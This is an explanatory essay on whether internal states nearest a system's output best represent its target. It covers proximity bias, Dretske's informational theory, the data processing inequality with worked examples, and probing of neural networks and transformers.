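# Do the internal states nearest a system's output best represent its target?

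## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system. A person who looks at a dog and says "dog" presumably has such a state, and it is part of a causal chain from the dog to the word. Light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina. Retinal cells send signals to the early visual areas of the brain, which drive activity in later areas, until a late pattern of firing activates the muscles of speech. An image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, has a similar structure. The input pixels correspond to the retina, the layers of artificial neurons to the brain areas, and the output label to the spoken word.

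Two questions about this chain are easy to confuse. The first is which item in the chain a given internal state, such as the late pattern of firing, is about: the dog, the light, the retinal image or the activity in the early visual areas. The second is which internal state represents a given thing, such as the dog. Researchers usually use correlations to answer both, and correlations tend to be strongest between neighbours in a causal chain. Proximity bias is the tendency of a measure of representation to favour whatever lies causally nearest, whether or not that is what the system represents.

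Suppose we are studying the late state, which responds to the dog only through the early visual areas. When a hedge hides half the dog, those areas may respond in a way that no longer fits the animal, and the late state follows them. Over many occasions, the late state will therefore usually correlate more closely with the early areas than with dogs. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, raise this objection to theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. People recognise dogs through things that look like dogs, and recognise those things through certain visible features, and the correlation with the late state gets stronger at each step inward. These theories therefore imply that a person who seems to be thinking about a dog is thinking about some of their own neurons.

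With the dog still as the target, a researcher can rank the internal states in two ways. If she scores each state by how well it predicts the spoken word, the last state before speech will almost always rank first, because little can go wrong between it and the word. This is true even when the person sees a fox and says "dog". If she scores the states by how much information they carry about the animal, the ranking can reverse. When the later states get information about the dog only through the retina, the retina carries at least as much of it as they do, because processing cannot add information about its source (this is the data processing inequality, the subject of the next section). Neither ranking is a satisfying answer, because few people want to say that the retina represents dogs, and the state that moves the tongue may represent only a word.

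### Vehicles, contents, probes and interventions

A vehicle is an internal state that represents something, and its content is what it represents. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains content through truth conditions: a representation divides the ways the world could be into those that make it true and those that do not. If the late state represents that a dog is present, it is correct when there is a dog and mistaken when there is only a fox. Upstream and downstream mean earlier and later in the chain from input to output. Proximal and distal mean causally near to and far from a given state. For the late state, the early visual areas are proximal and the dog is distal.

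Not every internal state is a vehicle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of why a state has the content it has from the question of why it has any content at all. Heart rate rises with excitement and so carries information about it, but it would be odd to say that the heart represents excitement as a thought does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, therefore starts from the neutral term "internal state" and distinguishes four claims about such a state: that it carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that the information is in a usable format, and that the system uses it.

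These distinctions give a decent reason for preferring later states to the retina, independent of how near a state is to the output. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but it takes several more stages of processing to untangle. Later visual areas hold no more information, but they hold it in a form that is easier to use. It is less clear how strong this reason is, because "usable" is relative to a user. As Baker and colleagues point out, every sighted person's brain contains a highly specialised decoder for that person's own retina, so in a sense the retinal format is perfectly usable too.

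The usual way to test for a usable format is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen variable from a network's internal activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. If a linear probe can tell dogs from other animals using one layer's activations, the next stage of the network could plausibly do so too. However, the probe's success does not show that the network uses this information, and the layer might have no effect on what the network does next. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a format the probe cannot handle.

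An intervention tests whether a system actually uses an internal state. The experimenter sets that state to a chosen value and looks at what changes downstream. In one well-known line of work, a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction, but experimenters can alter the monkey's judgements by interfering with visual area MT, which is a large part of why neuroscientists say that MT represents motion. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further and ties a state's content to its causal role, at least in some cases. In its example, two inputs drive an internal variable. Setting that variable to 0 by hand overrides the inputs, and the output changes as it should if the variable stood for what it seems to stand for.

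Proximity bias can affect interventions too. Stimulating the nerves that drive the tongue would also change the spoken word, but nobody would conclude that those nerves represent dogs. Whether a state represents dogs depends on whether intervening on it produces the pattern of effects one would expect from a state with that content.

### Three things "target" can mean

The target is what a system ought to represent, but writers use the word for at least three things. It can mean the output, which is whatever the system says or does. It can mean the training label, which is the answer a teacher or paid annotator attached to an example. Or it can mean the condition in the world, such as the animal in front of a camera.

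The animal in a photograph, the label an annotator gives it and the network's output can all differ. Suppose the photograph shows a fox at dusk, the annotator mistook it for a dog and labeled it "dog", and the trained network outputs "wolf". An internal state that responds to this photograph as it does to other foxes matches the animal but not the label or the output. A state just before the output probably resembles the network's response to wolves. We can't say which of the two states best represents the target until we specify what the target is.

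In most pictures, unlike this one, the animal, the label and the output all agree, so a state that correlates with one of them correlates with the other two. Such pictures can't show which of the three the state tracks, however many there are. That takes pictures that the annotator or the network got wrong. The choice of target also depends on the researcher's goal. An engineer who wants to predict the network's next answer has good reason to score internal states against the output. Anyone who wants to know whether the network represented the fox before it gave the wrong answer has to score them against the animal, and needs a better source than the annotator for what the animal was.

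### Causal, informational and teleosemantic theories

Philosophers have mostly worked on what gives a particular state its content. Causal theories start from the idea that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who considered a photograph of Judy, one of two identical twins. The photograph looks just as much like her twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. The simplest causal theory, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Nobody defends this starting point, because foxes in poor light, LSD, an electrode, or someone asking what kind of animal Fido is can also cause a "dog" state. Causal theorists disagree mainly about how to separate the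 causes that fix content from the rest.

Informational theories replace causation with a statistical or lawlike dependence. The classic version is Fred Dretske's, from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

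where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is some.

Dretske required certainty for three reasons. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is round (0.91) without carrying the information that it is red and round, since the probability of both may be lower than 0.9. Second, he wanted information to survive copying. His "xerox principle" is that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The principle fails below certainty because two links at 0.91 can leave the ends of the chain connected at only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. Third, he wanted information to yield knowledge, and someone who draws a ball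 from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know from the odds alone that it is red.

Information in this sense cannot be false. If the late state carries the information that a dog is present, a dog is present. If foxes sometimes set off the same state, the probability of a dog given that state is below 1, so the state does not carry the information that a dog is present, even when one is. At most it carries the information that there is a dog or a fox. Anything that would have been a mistake becomes part of the content, and so does not count as a mistake. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on whether the internal states of language models mean anything, gives this as a main reason why philosophers widely think that causal and informational relations are not enough for content.

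Dretske knew all this and gave a two-part answer. First, he defined certainty relative to "channel conditions", background facts that one may treat as fixed, such as the gauge's spring not having gone slack. Second, he distinguished information from belief. A child who learns to pick out birds under a teacher's correction acquires a type of internal state whose function is to carry the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers a state of that type, that instance fails to perform its function, and the child has a false belief. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that nothing marks the point where learning stops. An aeroplane that fooled the child the day after the lessons ended would presumably have fooled the child the day before, so one could equally say that the child learned "bird or aeroplane". Replying that the teacher meant birds makes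 the theory rely on the content of the teacher's thoughts, when content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Later informational theorists dropped the demand for certainty, partly because one natural state rarely makes another certain. They compare probabilities instead and hold that a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, which allows for some errors. Under the xerox principle, a late visual state carries information about every earlier link in the causal chain, so Dretske needed a separate account of which link a person perceives. The rule of strongest dependence picks a single link, but usually the nearest one, a problem called proximity bias.

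Teleosemantic theories, which *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s, hold that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, was selected or trained to do. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, but it is a thermometer rather than a barometer if its job is to measure temperature. Error poses no special difficulty for these theories, because a thing can fail to perform its function. Biological versions rest on natural selection, which the section on the toad discusses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that on Nicholas Shea's version learning and design can also supply functions, so a trained network might qualify.

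### The dog, the retina and the fox

The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a distant object and not the nearer causes through which the object acts. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why a state means that there is a cow and not that there is a cow-shaped impression on the retina. It seems hard to deny that the state does mean the cow. A person who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if the person's visual state were about a pattern of light.

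The disjunction problem is to explain why the late state means dog and not dog-or-fox, given that both dogs and foxes can set it off. These candidates are at the same distance from the brain, whereas the dog and its retinal image lie at different points on a single causal path.

A proposal can help with one of these problems without helping with the other. Suppose that only causes operating under normal conditions (good light, a short distance, nothing in the way) fix content. That excludes most foxes, but it doesn't exclude the retinal image, which is still present in good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against the proposal. Conversely, a rule that a visual state may represent only objects outside the body would exclude the retina but not the fox.

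Fodor's own solution runs into the same difficulty. He proposed that foxes set off the "dog" state only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off whether or not foxes did, and that this asymmetry makes the state mean dog. But if we assume for simplicity that dogs produce only one kind of retinal image, the asymmetry between dogs and that image favors the image. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the state, but the old image would still cause it. If the image stopped causing the state, dogs would stop causing it too. The theory therefore implies that the state means the image. When dogs produce many kinds of image, and barking can also set off the state, there is no single link on which the others depend, and the theory may not assign the state any content.

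Writers do not always separate the two problems. Landau and Keren treat both the points along the path from the dog to the brain and a horse seen in bad light as part of Fodor's challenge. Artiga and Sebastián warn that the term "distality problem" is itself applied both to theories that leave open the choice between near and far causes and to theories that choose wrongly. Garson calls a further question the vertical problem: given that a toad's visual state is about the worm in front of it, does the state represent the worm as a worm, as food or as a small long thing that moves?

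The distality and disjunction problems overlap in one case. Dogs produce many different retinal images when they are near or far, in sun or in shade, so no single image is a good candidate for what the late state represents. But someone could still claim that the state represents something on the retina, either this image or that one or any of many others. To rule this out, a theory needs a reason to prefer one distant dog to a long disjunction of things close by.

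## A chain of noisy stages worked through in numbers

A system small enough to calculate by hand makes it easy to see why correlations grow towards the output. Let W, for world, be the animal in front of a camera, which is a dog half the time and a fox the other half. An early internal state A depends only on W, a late internal state B depends only on A, and the output Y, the word "dog" or "fox", depends only on B. Each of the four variables has two possible values, and each of the three links passes on the wrong value 10% of the time, at random.

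B is one link from Y, so they agree 90% of the time. B is two links from W, and it matches W when both links copy correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or when both go wrong and the errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), for a total of 82%. A agrees with W 90% of the time and with Y 82% of the time. The output Y is correct about the animal 75.6% of the time.

### Mutual information

Rates of agreement are a fair measure here because dogs and foxes are equally common. If nine in ten animals were dogs, a state stuck on "dog" would agree with the world 90% of the time but carry no information about which animal was present. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, corrects for this by measuring how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

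The definition starts from single events. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-eight event carries 3. The logarithm is less arbitrary than it looks. As Isaac notes in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (2017), any measure that falls as probability rises, and that adds up across independent events, has to be proportional to it. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the average of this quantity over the variable's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It expresses how uncertain the variable is. Mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows the other:

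I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

W has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows A has a 10% chance of being wrong about the animal, so the remaining entropy is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. A therefore carries about 0.53 bits about W. Someone who knows only B has an 18% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.68 bits of entropy, so B carries about 0.32 bits about W.

| Pairs of variables | Links between them | Agreement | Mutual information |
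|---|---|---|---|
| W and A, A and B, B and Y | 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| W and B, A and Y | 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| W and Y | 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 bits |

Mutual information is an average over all occasions, so it does not measure what B indicates on a particular one. Martínez reports in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* that this is why Dretske thought it unsuitable for a theory of representation. On Dretske's own definition, which requires certainty, no state in this chain ever carries the information that a dog is present.

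Mutual information is also symmetrical: B carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about B. Isaac points out that aboutness is not symmetrical, since the word "dog" refers to dogs but dogs do not refer to the word. In the chain, B shares 0.53 bits with its cause, A, and the same amount with its effect, Y, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether B stands for A or Y.

### The data processing inequality

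The figures in the table fall with every extra link, as they would for any error rate between zero and a half. The general result is the data processing inequality. It applies to Markov chains, which are sequences in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. If W affects B only through A, then B carries no more information about W than A does.

The proof is short. There are two ways to count the information that A and B jointly carry about W. One can start with A and add whatever B contributes for someone who already knows A, or start with B and add whatever A contributes for someone who already knows B. The totals must be equal:

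I(W; A) + I(W; B | A) = I(W; B) + I(W; A | B).

Because B depends on W only through A, B adds no information about W once A is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, since an extra observation never increases uncertainty on average. So I(W; A) is at least as large as I(W; B). In the example, 0.53 = 0.32 + 0.21, where the 0.21 bits are the information about W lost in the link from A to B.

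The same reasoning applies in reverse. If B adds nothing about W once A is known, then W adds nothing about B once A is known, so a Markov chain read from the end is still a Markov chain. B therefore carries at least as much information about Y as A does. It also carries at least as much information about A, its near cause, as about W, its distant one.

In a chain like this, the state nearest the output predicts the output best but predicts the world less well than the earlier state does. The calculation does not depend on what A and B represent, or on whether they represent anything. The table would be identical if W were a rumour and A and B were two people who passed it on with the same error rate. Ranking the states by either score therefore shows something about their order but very little about their content.

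The theorem can also support a positive conclusion about internal states. *Neural Representations Observed*, which argues that neuroscientists routinely observe neural representations in the laboratory, applies it to working memory tasks, in which an animal must act on a stimulus that is no longer present. If the behaviour carries information about the stimulus, some internal state in between must carry at least as much. This assumes that the behaviour depends on an internal state during the delay, which, according to the paper, is easy to demonstrate by removing the animal's brain. Likewise, because Y carries 0.20 bits about W, A and B must each carry at least 0.20, even if nobody measures them. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think the information is somewhere in the animal, but it doesn't identify which of the states that carry it is the representation.

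### Networks without noise

Half of the lesson about proximity depends on noise. Most trained networks run without noise, so the same input always produces the same activations. Each complete layer is a fixed function of the one before it, so the output is a fixed function of any complete layer. Someone who knew every activation in an early layer could, with enough time, calculate the output exactly. Every complete layer therefore carries all the information about the output.

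Language models usually pick their next word at random from computed probabilities, but this randomness enters after the last layer. The complete state of any layer determines those probabilities, so the word can still be predicted equally well from any of them.

A hallway light has two switches and is on when exactly one is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A small network computes whether the light is on. Its first layer has one unit for each switch. Its second layer has one unit that fires when only the left switch is up and another that fires when only the right one is. The output fires if either second-layer unit does.

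| | First layer | Second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete layer, about the output | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Single unit, about the output | 0 bits | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Complete layer, about the two switches | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

The middle row shows the familiar gradient towards the output. The position of one switch doesn't help predict the light, because the other switch is equally likely to be up or down. When a single second-layer unit fires, the state of the light is certain, but when it doesn't, some uncertainty remains. A scientist who recorded one unit at a time would therefore find that correlation with the output rises from layer to layer, even though the whole layers are equally informative about the light. Restricting how a layer is decoded produces a similar gradient. A linear probe classifies at most 75% of cases correctly from the first layer but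 all of them from the second, where it only has to add two numbers.

Measurement noise can have the same effect, even when the system itself has no noise. Brain scans and electrodes give imperfect readings of a small share of the cells in an area, and they may miss the activity that determines the output. Almost every comparison between stages involves single units, noisy measurements or limited readers, which is presumably why the gradient is so common.

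The bottom row shows that, even without noise, a late state can lose information about the input and keep everything about the condition that matters. The second layer no longer distinguishes both switches up from both switches down, but the light is the same in either case. Martínez gives a natural example. Vervet monkeys have about three alarm calls, for leopards, eagles and snakes, and these cannot convey all the ways a predator might approach.

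Training encourages networks to discard information selectively in this way. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) proves that minimising the standard classification loss, averaged over the data, implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the activity just before the decision layer. By the inequality, that activity cannot carry more information about the category than the input does. If training reaches this limit, the last hidden layer carries as much information about the category as the first. However, the category here is the training label. If annotators systematically label foxes as dogs, the same training favours keeping information that helps to predict their mistakes, but not information that distinguishes the two animals.

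### Side inputs, memory and feedback

The inequality assumes that everything B receives about W comes through A. Memory is the simplest way to break this assumption. Suppose the animal stays where it is while A takes three readings, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, and B stores them and takes the majority value. B, the later state, is now right 97.2% of the time and carries 0.82 bits about W, whereas A never carries more than 0.53 bits at any one moment.

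This does not contradict the theorem, because B carries less than the 0.86 bits that the three readings carry together. The theorem applies only when the earlier stage includes everything through which the world affects the later one. The single state A does not meet that condition, and early states at a single moment often don't.

Side inputs work in the same way, and they can help even if they carry no information about the target on their own. For example, a dark patch in an image may come from dark fur or from dim light. A separate measurement of the light level does not reveal the fur's colour by itself, but a state that combines it with the patch's brightness can indicate that colour better than the patch alone.

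A memory of this particular animal from a second ago can make up for what the earlier stages failed to pass on. A network's general knowledge of how dogs look can't, because it is the same on every occasion and so carries no information about which animal is present now. It can still help a later stage lose less of what it receives.

Feedback makes "earlier" and "later" ambiguous. If B sends signals back to A, A's later state depends partly on B's earlier state, so an early visual area may carry more information about the animal some time after it first responds. Treating the entire system at each moment as one stage restores the chain. Without new input from outside, the entire system cannot gain information about the animal, though any one part can gain it from the rest.

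Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have side inputs built into every layer. A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and a mechanism called attention lets the activations at one position draw on those at other positions. For example, in the input "The capital of France is", the activations at the last position initially reflect only the word "is" and its place in the sequence. A few layers later, they may also carry information about France, because attention has copied it there. The information about the country measured by a probe that reads only the last position will then increase with depth.

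The complete layer, with all positions taken together, cannot gain information about the input, by the inequality, because it is a function of the complete layer below. The information about France was in the network from the start, at another position. The last position also gains information about the output. The network computes its next word from the final activations there, so these determine the probabilities of every possible next word. The activations at the same position a few layers earlier generally do not, because some of the necessary information is still at other positions. Information about the output can therefore rise steeply from layer to layer at a single position, even in a network whose complete layers are all equally informative about it.

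### The inequality as an objection to informational theories

Philosophers have used the inequality to make more precise the objection that, on informational theories, states represent their near causes. Heemskerk (2024) reports this use in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* and cites Manolo Martínez's 2019 review of Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* as an example. Heemskerk states the theorem in its usual form, which says that a late state has no more information about the distant cause than the intermediate state has. The objection depends on the backward form, which says that the late state has at least as much information about the intermediate state as about the distant cause. In the four-variable chain, B shares 0.53 bits with A and only 0.32 with W, so if B represents whatever it shares most information with, it does not represent the animal.

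One response is to stop ranking candidates by the strength of the dependence. On Heemskerk's reading, this is part of why the philosopher Nicholas Shea does not use mutual information. Shea requires only that a state change the probability of what it represents. B meets this condition for the animal, since it moves the probability of a dog from 50% to either 82% or 18%, but it also meets it for A and Y. Shea chooses among them by asking which one explains why evolution or learning preserved the resulting behaviour. If a state correlates with predators and makes an animal flee, it represents the predator, because avoiding predators is why the behaviour persisted. This removes the proximity bias, but only because information no longer determines which candidate is represented.

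Heemskerk keeps mutual information as the measure and replies that perception is almost certainly not a Markov chain, given its feedback connections and stored information. This reply helps in the version of the example with memory, where B shares 0.82 bits with the animal but only 0.56 with any single one of the three readings, because each reading has its own errors, which the majority corrects. Even by strength of dependence alone, the distant cause therefore ranks above each of the near ones.

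However, B shares a full bit with the three readings taken together, since they determine it completely. If "at least two of the three readings were dog" is an admissible content, it shares more information with B than the animal does. So the reply works only with a rule against combining near causes into a single candidate. Heemskerk leaves open the closely related question of whether a state will always share more information with a disjunction of things than with any one of them. In this example at least, breaking the chain replaces the distality problem with the problem of excluding the disjunction.

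Martínez argues that Shannon's theory provides the only notion of information a theory of representation needs, but that philosophers have used too little of it. In one of his models, two kinds of thing, such as two predators, are each present half the time. Each kind has one central property and four others that copy it with 95% reliability. An encoder describes all ten properties to a decoder in a limited number of bits, and the error is the share of properties the decoder gets wrong. Adding bits reduces the error a lot up to 2 bits and much less beyond that. The best 2-bit code uses one bit for each kind, set according to whether most of its five properties are present. Martínez counts a signal as a representation when it belongs to a code near such a "sweet spot", where a few bits capture most of what is going on. *The information-processing perspective on representation* (2025) adds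 the computation needed for encoding and decoding to the trade-off between bits and error.

His code is another majority vote, and one could again insist that each bit represents the vote and not the predator. Martínez finds it more natural to say that the encoder treats the properties as signs of the underlying kind, and that the signal stands for a typical member of that kind. The score supports this reading because it penalises errors about properties of things in the world. A score that penalised errors about the encoder's own sensory readings would reward good summaries of those readings instead. Martínez says relevance enters the theory through the score, and he accepts that biological functions have a role in a complete account. Shannon's mathematics can find the best code for a given definition of error, but it doesn't supply that definition.

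## Dretske's doorbell and the step from nearby causes to distant ones

A visitor presses the button beside a front door. The button closes a circuit, the bell rings, the sound vibrates the eardrum of a woman in the kitchen, and she hears the bell. She doesn't hear the button or her eardrum, but on Dretske's definition of information, her experience carries information about every link in this chain, as long as the wiring and her ears are working normally. A rule that picks the strongest dependence can't single out the bell, because the events at the button, the bell and the eardrum are all certain given her experience.

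Dretske discusses the doorbell case in the chapter on sensation and perception in his 1981 book. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post that quotes his discussion at length, divides it into two problems. A theory of content could pick out a cause too far back in the causal chain, implying that we hear buttons, or one too close to us, implying that we hear eardrums. Dretske answers each problem separately.

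### Why we don't hear the button

Suppose the doorbell's wires short-circuit, so that the bell sometimes rings when nobody is at the door. The woman's experience still carries the information that the bell is ringing, but it no longer carries the information that someone has pressed the button, because that depended on the bell ringing only when someone pressed the button.

In Dretske's terms, the experience gives the bell "primary representation" and the button only "secondary representation". In general, a state gives primary representation to B and secondary to P if its information about P depends on the informational link between B and P, but its information about B does not. The object we hear is the one that gets primary representation.

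The answer can change with the circumstances. If the button is so rusty that it squeaks loudly, the woman may hear it whether or not it is connected to the bell. Information about the button then reaches her through the squeak, independently of the bell.

The same test gives the wrong answer for the eardrum. If a small device in the ear sometimes made the eardrum vibrate just as the bell would, the woman's experience would still carry the information that her eardrum was vibrating that way, but not that the bell was ringing. By Dretske's definition, her experience would then give primary representation to the eardrum and only secondary representation to the bell. Dretske noticed this, and *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes him as writing that the distinction explains why we don't hear the button but "does not help explain" why we don't hear the eardrum.

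In a simple causal chain, the test favours the nearer of any two links. Applying it repeatedly leads from the button to the bell, then to the eardrum and into the auditory nerve. Fodor's asymmetry between causes likewise favoured the retinal image over the dog. Dretske's asymmetry therefore excludes causes that are too far away, but he needs something else to exclude causes that are too near.

### Why we don't hear the eardrum

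Dretske uses perceptual constancy to explain why a perceptual state doesn't carry information about the near causes. Constancy is the tendency of a thing's perceived properties to stay the same while the stimulation it produces changes. When a friend walks from two metres away to four, his image on the retina shrinks to about half its height, but he doesn't seem to shrink. A state that registers his height will therefore occur with many sizes of image. Since the state doesn't make any one of those sizes certain, it doesn't carry the information that the image has that size. It can still carry the information that he is six feet tall. Similarly, the doorbell sounds like the same bell from the kitchen and from upstairs, although it moves the eardrum differently.

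A system usually needs additional inputs to do this. Dretske's *Sensation and Perception* (1981) points out that light reaching the eyes is often ambiguous on its own, and that visual experience also draws on signals about the position of the eyes, head and body. Someone who tilts her head sees a lamp post as upright, even though its image on her retina is tilted, because her brain takes the angle of her head into account.

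We can use the asymmetry to choose only among conditions that the state carries information about. Because of constancy, the state doesn't carry information about any particular movement of the eardrum, so the bell seems to be the nearest remaining candidate.

This argument works well for a state that registers height alone, but visual experience usually registers distance too. A man's height and distance together determine the size of his retinal image, so an experience that carried precise information about both would also carry information about the image. Dretske could reply that a belief about the man's height leaves out his distance, but then constancy would support distant contents more clearly for beliefs than for the experiences to which he applied it.

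### The states nearest a response

Dretske's asymmetry compares two causes of an experience, such as a bell and a button, and does not involve the listener's response. It concerns what would happen if a link between those causes broke, not how strongly anything correlates while the links are intact. When the doorbell is working, the experience makes it equally certain that the bell rang and that the button was pressed. His text therefore does not support the claim that the stages nearest a response correlate best with it.

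Dretske comes closest to addressing this question when he points out that errors add up over imperfect links, but he draws no conclusion from this about which internal state best predicts a response.

One of Dretske's examples shows that nearness has little to do with how much information a state carries. He imagines a device that tells novice drivers when to change gear. A speedometer registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and a converter turns its reading into one of four tones, for speeds of 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99. The speedometer carries about 6.6 bits of information about the speed. The third tone carries 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities down to 25. The tones carry an average of about 1.7 bits across all the speeds.

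The speedometer's reading and the car's actual speed each determine the tone, so both share the same 1.7 bits with it, although the speedometer is closer to it. In a noisy chain, states nearer the output do correlate more strongly with it, but that result does not depend on Dretske's doorbell example.

Dretske himself is interested in the information lost between the speedometer and the tone. The tone is the same at 32 and 43 miles per hour, and he argues that a system can't classify anything until it ignores such differences. A late state may therefore be a better candidate for a classification than an early state that carries more information about the world. But the loss alone doesn't determine what the late state classifies, because the third tone corresponds equally well to a range of speeds on the road and a range of needle positions on the speedometer.

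### One object and two retinal patterns

A small example shows how much constancy achieves. Suppose an object is present half the time. When present, it produces one of two retinal patterns with equal probability, perhaps depending on whether it faces left or right. When it is absent, neither pattern occurs. An internal state fires if either pattern occurs.

The state fires exactly when the object is present, so the two share 1 bit of information. The first pattern occurs a quarter of the time, and the state is then certain to fire. The rest of the time, the state fires one time in three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether it fires. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits, so the state and the first pattern share about 0.31 bits. The state shares the same amount with the second pattern.

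The object is therefore a much better candidate than either pattern, even though both patterns are nearer to the state. The difference grows with the number of patterns. If the object produced ten equally likely patterns, the state would share only about 0.05 bits with each. Dretske's stricter definition gives the same ranking. When the state fires, the object is certainly there, but each of the two patterns has a probability of only one half, so the state doesn't carry the information that a particular pattern has occurred.

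However, "the first pattern or the second" describes something on the retina, and it is true exactly when the state fires. Like the object, it therefore shares 1 bit with the state and has a probability of 1 whenever the state fires. Dan Ryder, commenting on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, argues that Dretske's appeal to constancy gives no reason to prefer the distant object to this disjunctive proximal candidate.

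Ryder notes that the disjunction does even better once errors are possible. Suppose a decoy produces one of the two patterns, again with equal chance, on one in ten of the occasions when the object is absent. The state now fires on 55% of all occasions, including every occasion with a decoy.

| Candidate | Information shared with the state, no decoys | Information shared with the state, with decoys |
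|---|---|---|
| The object | 1 bit | 0.76 bits |
| The first pattern alone | 0.31 bits | 0.30 bits |
| One pattern or the other | 1 bit | 0.99 bits |

The object still scores well above each single pattern, but it now scores below the disjunction. Decoys lower the object's score but not the disjunction's, because a decoy puts one of the patterns on the retina when the object is absent. These are the cases where the state ought to count as mistaken.

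Dretske's asymmetry doesn't favour the object over the disjunction of the two patterns either. Suppose someone projects the patterns onto the retina at random. The state would still carry the information that one pattern or the other was present, but it would no longer carry information about the object. By Dretske's definition, then, the state represents the disjunction primarily and the object only secondarily. Constancy rules out each particular pattern as what the state represents, but the asymmetry favours the disjunction for the same reason that it favoured the eardrum.

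One could rule that content is never disjunctive, or that a state always represents the less disjunctive candidate. Peter Schulte's later theory of constancy, covered in the section on the toad, includes a rule of this sort. Ryder objects that some representations do have disjunctive contents. Jade, for example, is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. He adds that there is no single objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive conditions.

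A better reason to prefer the object is that it explains why these patterns go together. Dretske makes a related point in his 1983 summary of the book, where he says that a huge variety of sensory inputs can lead to the same belief although they have no physical property in common, and that what unites them is the information they carry. The blog post likewise suggests that parsimony might favour the distant object, as the one thing all its signs share. This seems right as a point about explanation, but the amounts of information are the same whether the object unites the patterns or someone has picked them arbitrarily, so the measure itself gives no reason to prefer a unifying cause.

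### Beliefs that don't reveal their source

Dretske's 1981 book has a second reply to the problem of near causes. Someone who believes that Elmer has died may have read it in the newspaper, heard it from a friend or watched it happen, and you can't tell which from the belief itself. In a voltmeter, by contrast, a voltage can move the pointer only by producing a current, then a magnetic field and then a turning force, so the pointer's position carries information about each of these steps as well as about the voltage. Dretske says this is why voltmeters don't believe anything.

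The reply extends constancy from different patterns within one sense to quite different sources, such as print, speech and sight. This makes it even less likely that the belief is about any particular route. But the belief about Elmer still depends on his death through some newspaper report, remark or sight of him. The blog post's author prefers this second reply to the first, but concedes that it leaves a similar disjunction.

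### The magnetic bacterium

By 1986, in *Misrepresentation*, Dretske was relying on function as well as information. His best-known example is a bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, where the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, these bacteria swim towards magnetic north and so move away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. As Feser (2010) explains the proposal, the mechanism's function may be to lead the bacteria to oxygen-free water. Its state would then mean that oxygen-free water lies in a certain direction. If a bar magnet held nearby made the bacterium swim the wrong way, the state would still mean this, but it would be false.

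But one could equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On that reading, the bar magnet causes no error. The bacterium registers the field around it correctly, but the field no longer points to safe water. The bacterium's need for oxygen-free water doesn't settle which reading is right, since in its normal surroundings an accurate indicator of the field would also meet that need.

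DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, use the example to contrast Dretske with Ruth Millikan. The magnets respond to the field and not to oxygen, so on an informational approach they seem to indicate north, but north in itself is of no use to the bacterium. Millikan starts instead from what the magnets do for the organism, which is to move it away from oxygen-rich water.

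Dretske accepted that the example fails. According to Garson, he held that an organism with only one mechanism for detecting a distant condition has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". With only one mechanism, every effect the distant condition has on the organism is also an effect of the near cause.

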